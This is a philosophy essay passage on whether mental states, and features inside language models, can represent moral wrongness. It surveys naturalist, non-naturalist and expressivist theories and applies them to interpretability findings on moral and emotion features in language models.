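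Cutter and Tye replied in 2014 that it can be rational to get rid of the pain itself, not just the injury it represents. That seems right, since pain is awful to experience whatever it represents. But then the badness of being in pain is different from the badness of the injury, and their theory explains only how a state could represent the badness of the injury.

Bain (2013), in *What makes pains unpleasant?*, argues that imperativism can't explain why pain gives us reasons to act. If a stranger shouts "Move!", the shout alone gives us little reason to move, but we have a good one if a car is coming. Bain thinks pain must represent something as bad to give us such a reason.

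Carruthers uses neuroscience to argue that valence isn't a command. Valence mostly involves the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes, and structures deeper in the brain, whereas he would expect commands to be in areas that plan movements or maintain goals. He also points out that people stare at gruesome accidents, though the command "Less of me!" should make them look away. These arguments are suggestive but not decisive. We don't know where in the brain a command about one's own experience would have to be, and someone might keep looking because her curiosity is stronger than her disgust.

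Carruthers has a better argument that imperativists need information too. Commands to avoid things would have been useless to our ancestors unless threats to survival prompted them. So valence must at least represent adaptive value, and he thinks we can then explain everything it does without mentioning commands. But a teleosemantic theory may give it imperative content anyway. If valence also persisted because it led animals to avoid threats, producing avoidance is one of its functions. Valence may well be what Millikan calls a "pushmi-pullyu" representation, which both describes and commands.

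### Is harm the same thing as badness?

Even if pain represents harm, we can ask whether it thereby represents anything as bad. Cutter and Tye's formula, which treats being bad for someone and being apt to harm her as the same property, suggests that it does. This is one of the more plausible identities a naturalist could propose. An injury that stops a pianist's hand from working is surely bad for her in at least one respect, even if it also gets her out of a concert she was dreading.

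It is much less plausible that being bad for someone is the same as lowering her fitness. Painless infertility greatly lowers a person's fitness, but it may not be bad for her if she never wanted children. Severe pain in old age may have almost no effect on her fitness and still be very bad for her. Fitness better explains why feelings evolved as they did, but bodily harm is easier to accept as a kind of badness.

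Kozuch compares his proposal to the discovery that water is H2O, so it doesn't matter that people can feel pain without having heard of fitness. But even if he is right about feelings, that doesn't settle whether badness is the lowering of fitness. Carruthers says in a footnote that valence "does not represent goodness or badness as such", and compares it to the rough sense of number that many animals have without number concepts. An animal's sense that one group is larger than another is about number because it tracks how many things there are. The comparison shows that valence is about goodness only if adaptive value is a kind of goodness.

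A non-naturalist can accept all these theories and say that harm is only a base property. On this view, the cat's pain represents its burns as harmful, and the harm is part of what makes the youths' act wrong, but the pain doesn't represent the wrongness. The pain also doesn't represent any non-natural badness that the harm brings with it, since an inert property can't help explain why animals evolved to feel pain. Prinz makes a similar distinction without appealing to non-natural properties. He says that fear represents danger but not the fact that danger is undesirable, because we can imagine someone who is indifferent to danger.

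Prinz thinks the evaluative part of an emotion lies in its effect on behaviour. Each emotion includes an inner command, "More of this!" or "Less of this!" When an emotion represents danger, he thinks the representation and the command together make the danger matter to the person. Tom Cochrane makes a related distinction in *3. Pain and pleasure* (2019) between representing something in a positive or negative manner and representing that it is positive or negative. On this approach, a state can be evaluative without tracking an evaluative property.

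The two approaches disagree about the patient on morphine. For Cutter and Tye, he fails to represent a fact about his injury, how bad it is for him. If the evaluative part is only a push towards action, he may represent all the facts and lack only the push. A push also doesn't seem enough to present something as good, since, as Kozuch notes, addicts can be strongly motivated to take a drug they find unpleasant. Anyone who thinks that how an experience feels depends entirely on what it represents can't treat unpleasantness as a separate push. Kinakin, in *Why representationalists can’t be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, argues similarly that such a person can't explain unpleasantness as a desire directed at the sensation.

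Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones set a useful test in *Do Emotions Represent Values?* Anyone who says that emotions represent value has to show that we need this relation to explain something. Harm, danger and adaptive value do fairly well on this test, because it is hard to explain what pain and fear are for without mentioning them. Badness passes only if it is one of these properties. The theories of Cutter and Tye, Prinz and Carruthers therefore make it plausible that a state can represent what is bad for a creature, if we already accept a naturalist account of what is bad for it.

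Being bad for a creature is also very different from being wrong. The youths may enjoy watching the fire, and on Carruthers's theory their pleasure represents something as adaptively good for them. The onlooker's horror should then represent something as adaptively bad for her. But burning a stray cat makes little difference to her prospects, and she is horrified by what the youths are doing to the cat.

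## Can anything other than causation connect a state to non-natural value?

A non-naturalist can accept that pain represents harm and fear represents danger, but she still has to explain how anyone can think about wrongness. Werner quotes Enoch, who asks how the word "good" can "latch onto that property", rather than another property or none, if goodness is causally inert and doesn't depend on how we respond to things. The same question arises about the thought the word expresses.

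Suikkanen thinks an answer must rule out several kinds of rival referent for "good". One is the long disjunction of natural descriptions that is necessarily coextensive with goodness. Another is a different non-natural property, such as rightness. A third is an artificial property, such as being good in our region of the universe and cruel everywhere else. Causal and informational theories never selected wrongness over the natural disjunction coextensive with it, so a non-causal theory that did would give the non-naturalist something new.

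A non-naturalist can't explain how "good" refers to a non-natural property just by defining the word. A definition in purely natural terms would make it refer to a natural property, and a definition that used evaluative terms would leave her to explain how those terms refer.

### Concepts that guide action

Ralph Wedgwood's theory is a form of conceptual role semantics, on which a concept's role in thinking, not what leads people to apply it, determines its content. Someone who understands "or" will infer "It is raining or snowing" from "It is raining", and also from "It is snowing". As Suikkanen explains, Wedgwood assigns "or" the meaning that makes these inferences valid and complete. They are valid if they never lead from a truth to a falsehood, and complete if the conclusion is true only when one of the two premises is true. Without completeness, "It is raining or snowing" could mean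 that it is raining, snowing or windy, since that also follows from each premise.

The rule for "ought" leads from a judgement to an intention, so a rational person who judges that she ought to call the police intends to call them. Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, sets out Wedgwood's similar rule for "better", on which someone who accepts that one option is better than another commits herself to choosing it if she chooses either. Intentions and preferences aren't true or false, so Wedgwood says they are correct when they fit the goals of practical reasoning, whatever those goals are. "Better than" then refers to the relation that holds between two options exactly when it is correct to prefer the first to the second.

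On this theory, a thinker needs no causal contact with value. The theory also deals with Moral Twin Earth, because if two communities both use "right" to settle what to do, they refer to the same property, however much they disagree about which acts are right. Enoch has adopted it with small changes. *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?* (Schroeter and Schroeter 2021) reports Matti Eklund's argument that anyone who thinks reality itself favours some ways of acting needs a principle of this kind. Without one, another community's "right" might stand for a different property from ours, and we would have no neutral words for asking whose property really matters.

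Werner objects with the example of Anya. She has a concept that plays the same part in her decisions as "ought" plays in ours, but she applies it to whatever would cause rabbits the most pain. She may even think this is part of what the concept means. Werner finds it incredible that her concept refers to what she ought to do.

Wedgwood could answer that Anya shares our concept and has appalling moral views. Much of the theory's appeal is that it allows people to be that badly wrong. But this answer doesn't meet Werner's more general complaint that the rule specifies what Anya will do once she has made a judgement, but not what the judgement has to fit. Sinclair similarly finds it hard to believe that a concept refers to a property in the world if someone can master it without being disposed to respond to anything in the world. The rules for "or" don't require any such response either, but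 nobody needs to suppose that "or" refers to a property in the world.

A concept's influence on action isn't generally a good guide to its reference. Schroeter and Schroeter describe a glutton whose life revolves around pizza. His concept of pizza guides his decisions as firmly as anyone's concept of rightness guides theirs, but it still refers to flat bread with toppings. One difference is that he would still call it pizza if he lost his appetite, whereas someone whose priorities changed might start calling different acts right. This gives Wedgwood some reason to treat "right" as a special case, but it doesn't explain how a concept could pick out a property just by guiding action.

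According to Sinclair, Wedgwood relies on independent arguments that moral concepts refer to properties, so their practical role only has to determine which properties those are. Sinclair replies that two concepts could then have the same role even though only one referred to anything. That would be odd, because mastering either concept would require the same abilities.

Suikkanen argues that even if Wedgwood can meet all these objections, validity and completeness don't separate betterness from its natural counterpart. If "better" refers to the long disjunction of natural descriptions that fits exactly those options it is correct to prefer, a belief that one option is better is still true if and only if it is correct to prefer that option, so both properties pass both tests. Wedgwood could add that "better" must refer to whatever makes the preference correct, but this would favour the natural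 property, since non-naturalists themselves say that a thing's base properties make it good or bad.

Wedgwood's theory requires a system to be able to reason from a judgement to an intention, so a device that sorted acts perfectly into right and wrong wouldn't qualify if it had no intentions. It might still be able to borrow the content from someone who had intentions. In *Normative Concepts*, Eklund imagines Martians who introduce the word "thgir" for whatever property the human word "right" stands for, and who take only a detached interest in which acts have it. Their word refers to rightness if ours does, but it doesn't guide anything they do. Such borrowing can't explain how our own word came to refer to rightness.

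### What an ideal thinker would conclude

On Laura and François Schroeter's connectedness model, as Werner describes it, we should interpret a whole tradition of thought and speech about wrongness, rather than one person's thoughts in isolation. Each thought gets its content from the tradition it belongs to. To find that content, we imagine perfecting the methods that members of the tradition already use to work out what they are talking about, and ask what they would conclude. The model allows a slave owner and an abolitionist to disagree about the same thing, even if they apply "wrong" to very different acts, because each treats the other's claims as claims about a shared topic.

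This can work well, as the case of John Dalton shows. He thought that atoms were indivisible, but Schroeter and Schroeter say we can reasonably interpret him as talking about atoms. He was trying to explain experiments on tin oxides and other compounds, and the structures we now call atoms explain those results. Democritus had a similar theory but no experiments that could tie his word to atoms rather than molecules.

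If wrongness is inert, nothing in the history of moral thought plays the part that those experiments played for Dalton, so the model has to rely on reflection. Werner asks what we should tell the ideal thinker before she starts. Most non-naturalists hold that someone could know every natural fact, reason faultlessly and still be mistaken about value. On that view, if we tell her only the natural facts, nothing ensures that she will settle on wrongness. If we tell her the moral facts too, we have to use words such as "wrong" or "reason", whose content we are trying to explain. Water doesn't raise this difficulty, because we can tell her about the clear liquid in the lakes and its chemical structure without calling it water, and she can work out that this is what she meant.

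Werner doesn't claim that a neutral description of the moral facts is impossible. He considers a comparison with conscious experience, where some philosophers think that no physical description tells us what red looks like and that we learn this by seeing it. Perhaps an ideal thinker could be acquainted with wrongness in a similar way. But we know what it is to see red, whereas acquaintance with an inert property would need explaining. A non-naturalist could also say that ideal reflection includes insight into moral truths, but then the insight would connect the thinker to wrongness, and the idealisation would contribute little.

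An ideal thinker who found Moore's arguments convincing would at least deny that by "wrong" she meant the natural disjunction. That would rule out the disjunction, but there might be many non-natural properties she could mean instead, or none. As Werner notes, the model may show that all our uses of "wrong" refer to the same property, if they refer at all, without showing which one.

On this model, a system must belong to a tradition and be able to reflect on its own use of a concept and correct that use in response to what others say. Its history matters as well as its abilities. Schroeter and Schroeter accept in *Metasemantics and Metaethics* that, on views of this type, an exact duplicate of a person on an unconnected duplicate planet wouldn't share her concepts. The relevant causal links connect thoughts to other thoughts, not wrongness to thoughts, so a non-naturalist can accept them.

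### Reference magnetism

Reference magnetism, which David Lewis discussed, is the view that when several properties fit the way people use a word, the word refers to the most elite of them. A property is elite to the extent that it marks a real similarity between the things that have it. Being gold is more elite than being fashionable, because all pieces of gold share an atomic structure, while two fashionable things, such as a trench coat and a dinner party, may have little in common. Naturalists can use reference magnetism to deal with the qua problem.

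Suikkanen combines magnetism with the principle that evaluative words refer to whatever would make our carefully considered moral convictions true. Goodness and its natural disjunction both meet this condition, because they belong to exactly the same things. Given magnetism, "good" then refers to whichever of them is more elite. A fair distribution of the world's resources is good, and so is Mary's helping her elderly aunt with the shopping. If non-naturalists are right, these share a simple, fundamental property, which is as elite as a property can be. Satisfying the disjunction only means that each matches some item on an enormous list. So "good" refers to goodness. If this argument works, it breaks the tie in the non-naturalist's favour, which Wedgwood's rules couldn't do.

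Werner replies that we can use magnetism only to choose among candidates that another theory has supplied, and causal theories supply no non-natural candidates. This is a good reason not to treat magnetism as a complete theory of content. But it doesn't refute Suikkanen, since his principle about our convictions supplies a non-natural candidate. If the things we are convinced are good have non-natural goodness, taking "good" to refer to that property makes those convictions true.

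A harder problem is that the principle about convictions doesn't settle what evaluative words refer to. Hilary Putnam showed that we can change what every word refers to and keep the same sentences true. "Eating meat is wrong" can be true if "eating meat" refers to trench coats and "wrong" to being fashionable, as long as we change the other words to match. Magnetism excludes fashionableness, but other non-natural properties are presumably just as elite as wrongness. Suikkanen therefore adds that each evaluative word has a place in a network of truisms, such as "the best option is the right one", and that its referent must have the corresponding place among the evaluative properties.

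This works only if no two evaluative properties have matching places in the network, and Werner doubts that we can be sure of that. If goodness and badness were the only basic evaluative properties and mirrored each other exactly, the network wouldn't determine which of them "good" refers to. A non-naturalist can answer this worry by first letting causation fix the reference of ordinary words. Once "burning a cat" refers to burning a cat, "good" can't refer to badness, because then the sentence "Burning a cat for fun is good" would be true. Lewis dealt with a similar worry about positive and negative charge by pointing out that negative charge occurs in the outer parts of atoms.

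It is less clear how to compare properties for eliteness. Schroeter and Schroeter doubt that any principled ranking favors a property that justifies actions over a sociological property as the referent of "morally right". The comparison also depends partly on which moral theory is true. If a thing's goodness depends only on how much pleasure it contains, the natural counterpart of goodness is containing pleasure, which is much more unified than a long list. Suikkanen thinks that even this property may be less elite than a simple, fundamental one. But a naturalist doesn't believe that goodness is simple and fundamental in the non-naturalist's sense, so this gives her no reason to change her mind. Suikkanen concludes only that if reference magnetism is viable, non-naturalists can use it as well as naturalists can.

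Magnetism could also make wrongness too easy to represent. Suppose a clerk has a word for any act that matches an item on a long list of natural descriptions, and the list happens to cover all and only the wrong acts. If eliteness outweighed everything else, her word would refer to non-natural wrongness even if she had never wondered whether anything was wrong. Suikkanen's theory can avoid this result because it also requires a system to have evaluative convictions and be able to draw inferences between them, for example from an option's being best to its being right.

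### Justification and reference

Most non-naturalists already believe there is a way of justifying moral beliefs, and Werner builds his own theory on it. He adapts the theory from Imogen Dickie's account of how thoughts come to be about particular objects. Dickie begins with two fairly modest claims. A thought about an object is true if and only if the object has the property the thinker attributes to it. And justification generally leads to truth, so someone with a justified belief will be unlucky if it is false and not merely lucky if it is true. She concludes that a person's beliefs are about the object on which their means of justification converges, that is, the object the beliefs would fail to match only through bad luck, given how the person justifies them.

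Many beliefs have more than one source of justification. Suppose you see tofu in the fridge, but your housemate shouts that there is none left. If you trust your eyes over your housemate, then on Dickie's view perception rather than testimony fixes what your thought is about. Werner prefers to look for the most basic source. If what your housemate says goes back to what somebody saw, perception is the basic source in either case.

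Werner then applies the theory to properties. Suppose people learn basic moral truths by rational insight, however that works. If insight in good conditions leads them, and not just by luck, to beliefs that match the facts about wrongness, then the concept they use in those beliefs refers to wrongness, even if wrongness causes nothing. A non-naturalist who isn't a sceptic already thinks some method of justification works this way, so she doesn't need a separate connection to explain content.

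The drawback is that moral reference now depends on moral knowledge. If no method of justification converges on wrongness, we have no beliefs about it, not even unjustified ones. He welcomes the connection because it reduces two problems to one, and philosophers have worked much harder on moral knowledge than on moral reference. But he admits that they haven't agreed on how to explain moral knowledge, and his theory of content needs such an explanation.

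Explaining content by justification may also seem circular. Dickie herself denies that justification comes first. She argues that we can tell what justifies a belief only if we have some idea of what would make it true, which requires knowing what it is about. Werner replies that this objection would count equally against causal theories, whose defenders must exclude the foxes that cause "dog" thoughts without assuming that those thoughts are about dogs. We can list good conditions for seeing, such as being awake and sober in decent light, without mentioning what anyone sees. A list for moral insight might include being calm, impartial and well informed.

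Werner's reply shows that the theory needn't be circular, but it also limits which accounts of moral knowledge he can use. Moore thought that we recognise basic moral truths as self-evident. If we have to understand a claim before we can see that it is self-evident, our thought already has its content when insight justifies it, so insight can't have given it that content. Werner accepts that the method of justification mustn't presuppose the content it explains. His 2023 defence of moral perception doesn't meet this condition, because it relies on a theory of content to show that the reliability of moral perceptions isn't just a coincidence.

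The theory doesn't clearly separate wrongness from its natural counterpart either. If insight leads people to judge all and only the wrong acts to be wrong, and not by luck, their judgements match the natural disjunction equally well and with no more luck. Saying that insight justifies beliefs about wrongness but not about the disjunction doesn't help, because we are trying to find out which of the two the beliefs are about. In a footnote, Werner considers Gunnar Björnsson's suggestion that insight might converge on a natural property that is at least as fundamental. He answers that this is unlikely, because non-naturalists usually regard evaluative properties as fundamental or close to it. This answer brings back something very like reference magnetism, since justification may make wrongness a candidate, but its being fundamental has to determine that the beliefs are about it.

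To qualify on this theory, a system must have beliefs it can justify. A thermometer measures temperature reliably, but it can't weigh sources of evidence against each other or give up a belief when a better source contradicts it.

### Representing a property that nothing has

Angela Mendelovici's work on reliable misrepresentation suggests another possibility, that a thought could be about non-natural wrongness even if nothing has that property. A state reliably misrepresents if it is mistaken in the same way every time the same circumstances arise, unlike an occasional error such as mistaking a fox for a dog. Colour experience may be an example. Suppose that ripe tomatoes reflect light in a certain way but don't have the simple redness they seem to have. Then everyone who sees one in daylight makes the same mistake, but the experience is still a good guide to which tomatoes are ripe.

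Mendelovici argues that tracking theories, on which a state represents what it tracks, have trouble allowing for states that are reliably mistaken. A tracking theorist will say that our colour experience of tomatoes represents the way they reflect light, and is therefore accurate. If Mendelovici is right that the experience could instead be reliably mistaken, we shouldn't assume that a state represents whatever it responds to. An onlooker's thought that it is wrong to hurt a cat could respond to cruelty but represent a simple, non-natural wrongness that no act has. She would be wrong every time, but her mistakes might still lead her to protect cats. J. L. Mackie similarly thought that moral judgements attribute objective values that don't exist.

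Nobody then has to explain how wrongness affects the onlooker, but her thought must get its content from somewhere else. Mendelovici holds, roughly, that the most basic kind of content comes from what it is like to be in a conscious state. On this view, a system must be able to feel something to represent anything in the basic way. The view is easier to accept for redness than for wrongness. Horror at cruelty may feel much like horror at an accident, and an accountant can judge that a fraud was wrong without feeling anything in particular. A defender could say that the accountant's thought gets its content indirectly from other, more vivid experiences, but would still have to identify an experience that presents wrongness and nothing else.

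A non-naturalist could adopt this account of content and add that cruel acts have the property our feelings represent. Moral thoughts would then be about wrongness, and some would be true. But if feelings fix their own content and wrongness has no effects, it looks like luck that our feelings match the moral facts. The non-naturalist would still need to explain how we could have moral knowledge.

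### Evaluative thought as an attitude

Expressivists think that to judge an act wrong is to take an attitude towards it, such as disapproving of it or planning not to do it. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard (2009) says that, like a non-naturalist, he doesn't define normative terms in natural ones, but he thinks there is more to say about what they mean. Roughly, he holds that to think one ought to stop the youths is to plan to stop them if one is in the onlooker's position. Such a plan doesn't attribute a property to anything, so an expressivist can accept the argument's conclusion that no state represents an evaluative property.

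Expressivism also makes good sense of the cases that caused trouble for Wedgwood. Schroeter and Schroeter imagine a word whose only rule concerns what to intend and feel after applying it. Anne applies it only to selfless charity, Beth only to wanton cruelty and Doug only to eating pizza. Taking the word to express a commitment to certain intentions and feelings helps us predict what all three will do, whereas taking it to refer to maximising happiness helps at most with Anne. Sinclair likewise concludes that the most plausible form of conceptual role semantics for moral concepts supports the view that they don't refer to properties in the world. An expressivist can still say that "wrong" applies to wrong acts, as long as this doesn't imply that those acts share some further property that explains why the word applies.

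But we use "wrong" to do more than express attitudes. We collect beliefs about what is wrong, check them for consistency and accept other people's testimony, much as we do with beliefs about gold. Schroeter and Schroeter think these habits give us some reason to interpret a word as at least purporting to refer to a stable property.

We also use "wrong" in sentences that don't express disapproval. Someone can accept that if stealing is wrong, then getting your little brother to steal is wrong, without disapproving of either. Expressivists have to explain what "wrong" means in that conditional, and why the conditional and the premise that stealing is wrong together imply that getting your brother to steal is wrong. This is the Frege–Geach problem. Some expressivists now adopt the standard linguistic account of how the meanings of sentences depend on their parts, and use attitudes only to explain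 why moral words have the meanings they do. As Schroeter and Schroeter point out, the problem remains, because expressivists still need attitudes that conflict with and follow from one another just as moral claims do. For example, the attitude of thinking that eating meat isn't wrong has to differ from having no view about it, and also from disapproving of people who don't eat it.

On an expressivist view, to think evaluatively a system needs to be able to plan, approve or disapprove, including about situations it will never face. It doesn't need to detect anything special about wrong acts. But David Merli has pointed out that people can become cynical about morality while still understanding moral words. A retired judge who no longer cares what anyone does can presumably still think that embezzlement is wrong. An expressivist could appeal to the attitudes he used to have, or to those of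 the people who taught him the word, but then his current plans and feelings would not be all that determines whether his thought is evaluative.

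## What evaluative content could features of a neural network have?

Feature W, which responds to descriptions of wrongful acts, has so far been hypothetical, but researchers have found features much like it in real language models. How they find these features matters here because people supply the moral labels in the experiments.

### How researchers find and test features

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. We can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature's activity is how far the point lies along the feature's direction. In a space with only three dimensions, suppose that W's direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and that a word's activations are (2, 0, 1). W's activity is then:

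0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations for each of two kinds of passage and subtract one average from the other. Another way is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to distinguish the two kinds using only the activations. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) turned each text into 2,048 numbers at each of 16 layers and trained probes to separate sentences about a moral concern, such as fairness, from matching neutral sentences. The weights a probe learns for these numbers define the direction.

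Both methods need examples that someone has already sorted, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations by adding together a few features from a very large set. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it, so they use their judgement after the features are learned instead of before.

A feature might respond to a topic rather than to anything good or bad about it. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes how to check for this by comparing good and bad news built on the same starting prompt. A feature for illness would respond the same way to a recovery and a relapse, but a feature for good and bad should move in opposite directions.

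A direction might also separate two kinds of text without affecting anything the model does. Researchers test this by steering, or adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running. Adding three times W's direction to the activations above gives (3.8, 0, 3.4), which raises W's activity from 2 to 5. If the model then condemns acts more harshly, W affects its output. However, strong steering can damage the model. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), text steered towards joy scored 8.45 out of 10 for coherence, but text steered towards anger scored 2.43.

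### Moral concerns, emotions and a feature for "good"

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral features in fourteen models. They used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged the activations for about 200 scenarios and subtracted the average for a comparison group, such as breaches of social convention. They then tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven models trained only to predict text, all five directions picked out the relevant posts better than chance, though some of the differences were small.

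Yu and colleagues then steered the models as the models answered a questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of the 70 model-concern pairs, the answers shifted steadily as the steering grew stronger. Using sparse autoencoders, they also found that care divides into narrower features, including one for physical suffering and one for emotional distress. They take their results to support the view that morality has several dimensions and doesn't reduce to harm. But the results are more direct evidence of how people write. People may discuss betrayal and injury in different terms even if both are wrong for the same reason.

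In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They used the stories to find a direction in the model's activations for each emotion. The main dimension along which these directions varied had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

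They also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and gave each activity a rating like those of chess players. The more an activity activated the "blissful" direction, the higher its rating tended to be (a correlation of 0.71). The relationship was reversed for "hostile" (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" raised ratings by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. If the ratings work as they do in chess, the model would choose an activity it had previously chosen half the time about 77% of the time after the "blissful" increase, and about 15% of the time after the "hostile" decrease.

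Such a direction could represent an emotion without representing what the emotion is about. A novelist can describe a terrified character without being in danger or thinking that anyone is. On Prinz's theory, fear represents danger, but the "terrified" direction might represent only terror. One experiment suggests that it represents more. In the experiment, a user tells the model that she feels great after taking Tylenol and wants more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the direction became more active, though nobody in the text was afraid. The increase may have been a response to the danger or part of how the model prepared an alarmed reply.

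*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that emotions in animals reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, while the features in Claude affect its output without doing this. Theories that explain the content of feelings by what feelings do for an animal may therefore not apply to these features.

A feature that seems to represent "good" can turn out to represent something else. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) gave the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements about values, such as that abortion should be legal, and asked whether it supported them. One direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation in its activations and closely matched its answers. Activity along this direction correlated at 0.964 with a separate measure of how positive or negative words are. But when the model judged simple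 facts, such as whether "a" comes before "b" in the alphabet, activity along the same direction correlated at 0.995 with a measure of truth.

Steering along this direction could make the model defend a false answer. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary by writing that "i" comes before "h". Calling this a feature for agreement seems at least as accurate as calling it a feature for goodness, which Lu and colleagues might have done if they had stopped after testing values.

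### What the experiments leave open

These experiments support the causal claims that certain kinds of text activate a feature and that its activity changes what the model writes. Suppose a researcher established both claims about W beyond doubt. A naturalist would say that wrongness is one of the natural properties of the acts described in the text. A follower of Moore would say that the acts have a further, inert property. Mackie, who thought that objective values don't exist, would say that the acts aren't wrong, though people believe they are.

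All three theories are compatible with the same facts about what happened to the cat, how people reacted and what they wrote. They therefore predict the same activations and the same effects of steering, so neither kind of evidence gives us a reason to prefer one theory over the others.

The experiments are more useful for comparing natural properties. Yu and colleagues used breaches of convention as a comparison, so their directions seem to respond to something more specific than a broken social rule. A naturalist could use similar comparisons to choose between the natural properties that W might represent.

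### From acts to activations

Suppose some youths once burned a cat. Its cries horrified a witness, who thought the act was wrong and told a reporter. The reporter wrote an article calling the act cruel and sickening, and years later a company included the article in a network's training text. As the network learned to predict text, an algorithm strengthened the connections that made W active after descriptions of cruelty, because W's activity helped predict the condemnation that usually followed. Those connections now activate W when the network receives a new description of someone burning a cat.

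The results of Yu and colleagues fit this account, since the moral directions were already present in models that had only learned to predict text. Developers usually then train a model on examples of good answers or comparisons between better and worse ones. In the study, such training strengthened some directions and weakened others. People's judgements can therefore also affect W by influencing which answers developers reward.

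Wrongness is at the start of the causal path leading to a network's feature if it is a natural property, such as causing suffering for no benefit, but it is nowhere on that path if it is non-natural and causally inert.

Everything at the start of the path affects W through what people thought and wrote. Many medieval writers condemned lending money at interest. If a network learned only from their books, W would probably be active for an ordinary mortgage. If nearly all the writers had accepted some cruel practice, W would probably be inactive for it. So W might represent another natural property, that of being the kind of act that writers condemn. W may well match this property better than suffering.

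It doesn't follow that W represents condemnation, any more than a thought about a dog represents the pattern on the retina. W stays active when the wording changes, so it probably isn't about particular words. But suffering and condemnation can both stay the same when the wording changes, so this doesn't help us choose between them. To do that, a researcher would have to test W on harmful acts that few people condemn and on harmless acts that many people condemn.

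### Can a network borrow the meaning of "wrong"?

A non-naturalist may be glad that W depends so heavily on human language. If people refer to non-natural wrongness when they use the word "wrong", a network that learns from their writing might inherit that reference.

The idea comes from Saul Kripke's account of names. As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains it, a word passes from speaker to speaker along a chain of communication. A person can use "zebra" to talk about zebras because she belongs to a chain that began with zebras, even if she has never seen one and knows little about them.

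Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this account to language models. They imagine Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a false sentence he read, that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano. If ants happened to leave tracks in the shape of that sentence, the tracks wouldn't be about anyone. A model that learned from the sentence is more like Luke than like the ants, because the history of its training text leads back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the model's words may refer to things it has never encountered, provided it belongs to the community that uses those words.

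Kripke also thought that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention, even implicitly, but warn against asking more of models than of children. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that models don't need this intention, because their training preserves the reference of names and many general terms. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that the outputs have no meaning, but grants that people can gain knowledge from them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* proposes that models don't join human chains of communication, but that their outputs can have meaning because of their designers' intentions.

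The history of a word may also be too crude to determine what it refers to. Ostertag (2025), *Language Models and Externalism*, gives the example of "water". Oxygen has been involved in the history of the word for as long as water has, so the history alone doesn't explain why "water" refers to one and not the other. Our deference to chemists might explain it, if they use the word for pure samples of water but not for pure samples of oxygen. Ostertag doubts that chemists are so consistent. Even if they are, no similar explanation is available for "wrong", because wrongness and the natural property coextensive with it always occur together.

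Another difficulty is that these philosophers discuss the words a model writes, whereas W is a state inside it. W might count as the network's concept of wrongness if the word "wrong" activated it and steering with it made the model call acts wrong. But the direction that Lu and colleagues found suggests that a feature that makes a model reject an act may also make it reject a true statement about the alphabet. Even an appropriate link between W and the word might not be enough. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), inheriting a causal link to human usage may not secure reference unless learning or selection has also given the model functions that involve the world.

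Even if a network overcomes all these difficulties, it can inherit only the reference that human words already have. If people use "wrong" for a natural property, the network's word will refer to that property too. If expressivists are right that moral judgements express attitudes, there may be no property for it to refer to. If different communities use "wrong" for different natural properties, as Boyd's theory allows, training on text from all of them may leave the network's word without a unique referent. A non-naturalist who appeals to borrowing must therefore still explain how humans came to refer to wrongness.

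### What each theory says about W

On theories that explain a concept by its role in thinking, W would have to guide what the network does as well as what it writes about other people's conduct. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, provide some evidence that features can influence choices. They had seven models write passages about two "zones" with meaningless names, such as Zone K7. They then had each model process the passages again, steering it towards a pleasant or unpleasant state during those about one zone. Finally, they switched off the steering and asked the model to choose a zone.

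The text was the same for both directions of steering, so only the stored activations could affect the choice. In five of the seven models, positive steering reliably made the model more likely to choose that zone, and negative steering made it less likely. The effect was almost absent in a model trained only to predict text, and appeared mainly when its developers trained it to favour better answers over worse ones. Steering also changed the model's predictions about which zone someone else would choose, so the feature seems to present the zone as attractive to anyone. This still falls far short of Wedgwood's rule, which leads from a judgement to an intention.

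On teleosemantic theories, if W's function was to help predict condemnation, W performed that function whenever condemnation followed, whether or not the act was wrong. Training that rewards good moral advice might give W a different function, but W's content would then depend on what the training rewarded.

The table applies these and the other theories to W. "Natural counterpart" means the natural property that is necessarily coextensive with wrongness.

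| Type of theory | What W represents if wrongness is natural | What W represents if wrongness is non-natural and inert |
|---|---|---|
| Strict causal | Possibly wrongness. It helped to cause the text that shaped W, but so did other properties along the path. | Not wrongness. It had no effect on witnesses, writers or W. |
| Informational | Wrongness, if W is reliable enough. Information about the natural property simply is information about wrongness. | No definite answer. W carries equal information about wrongness and its natural counterpart, as in the example with eight kinds of act. |
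| Teleosemantic | Probably that condemnation will follow. W represents wrongness only if wrongness helps to explain why W was useful in training. | Not wrongness. We can explain W's usefulness by what people write, without mentioning a non-natural property. |
| Conceptual role | Wrongness, if W guides the network's choices as a moral judgement guides a person's. Predicting moral language isn't enough. | Possibly wrongness, on the same condition. The role doesn't require wrongness to cause anything, but it doesn't exclude the natural counterpart. |
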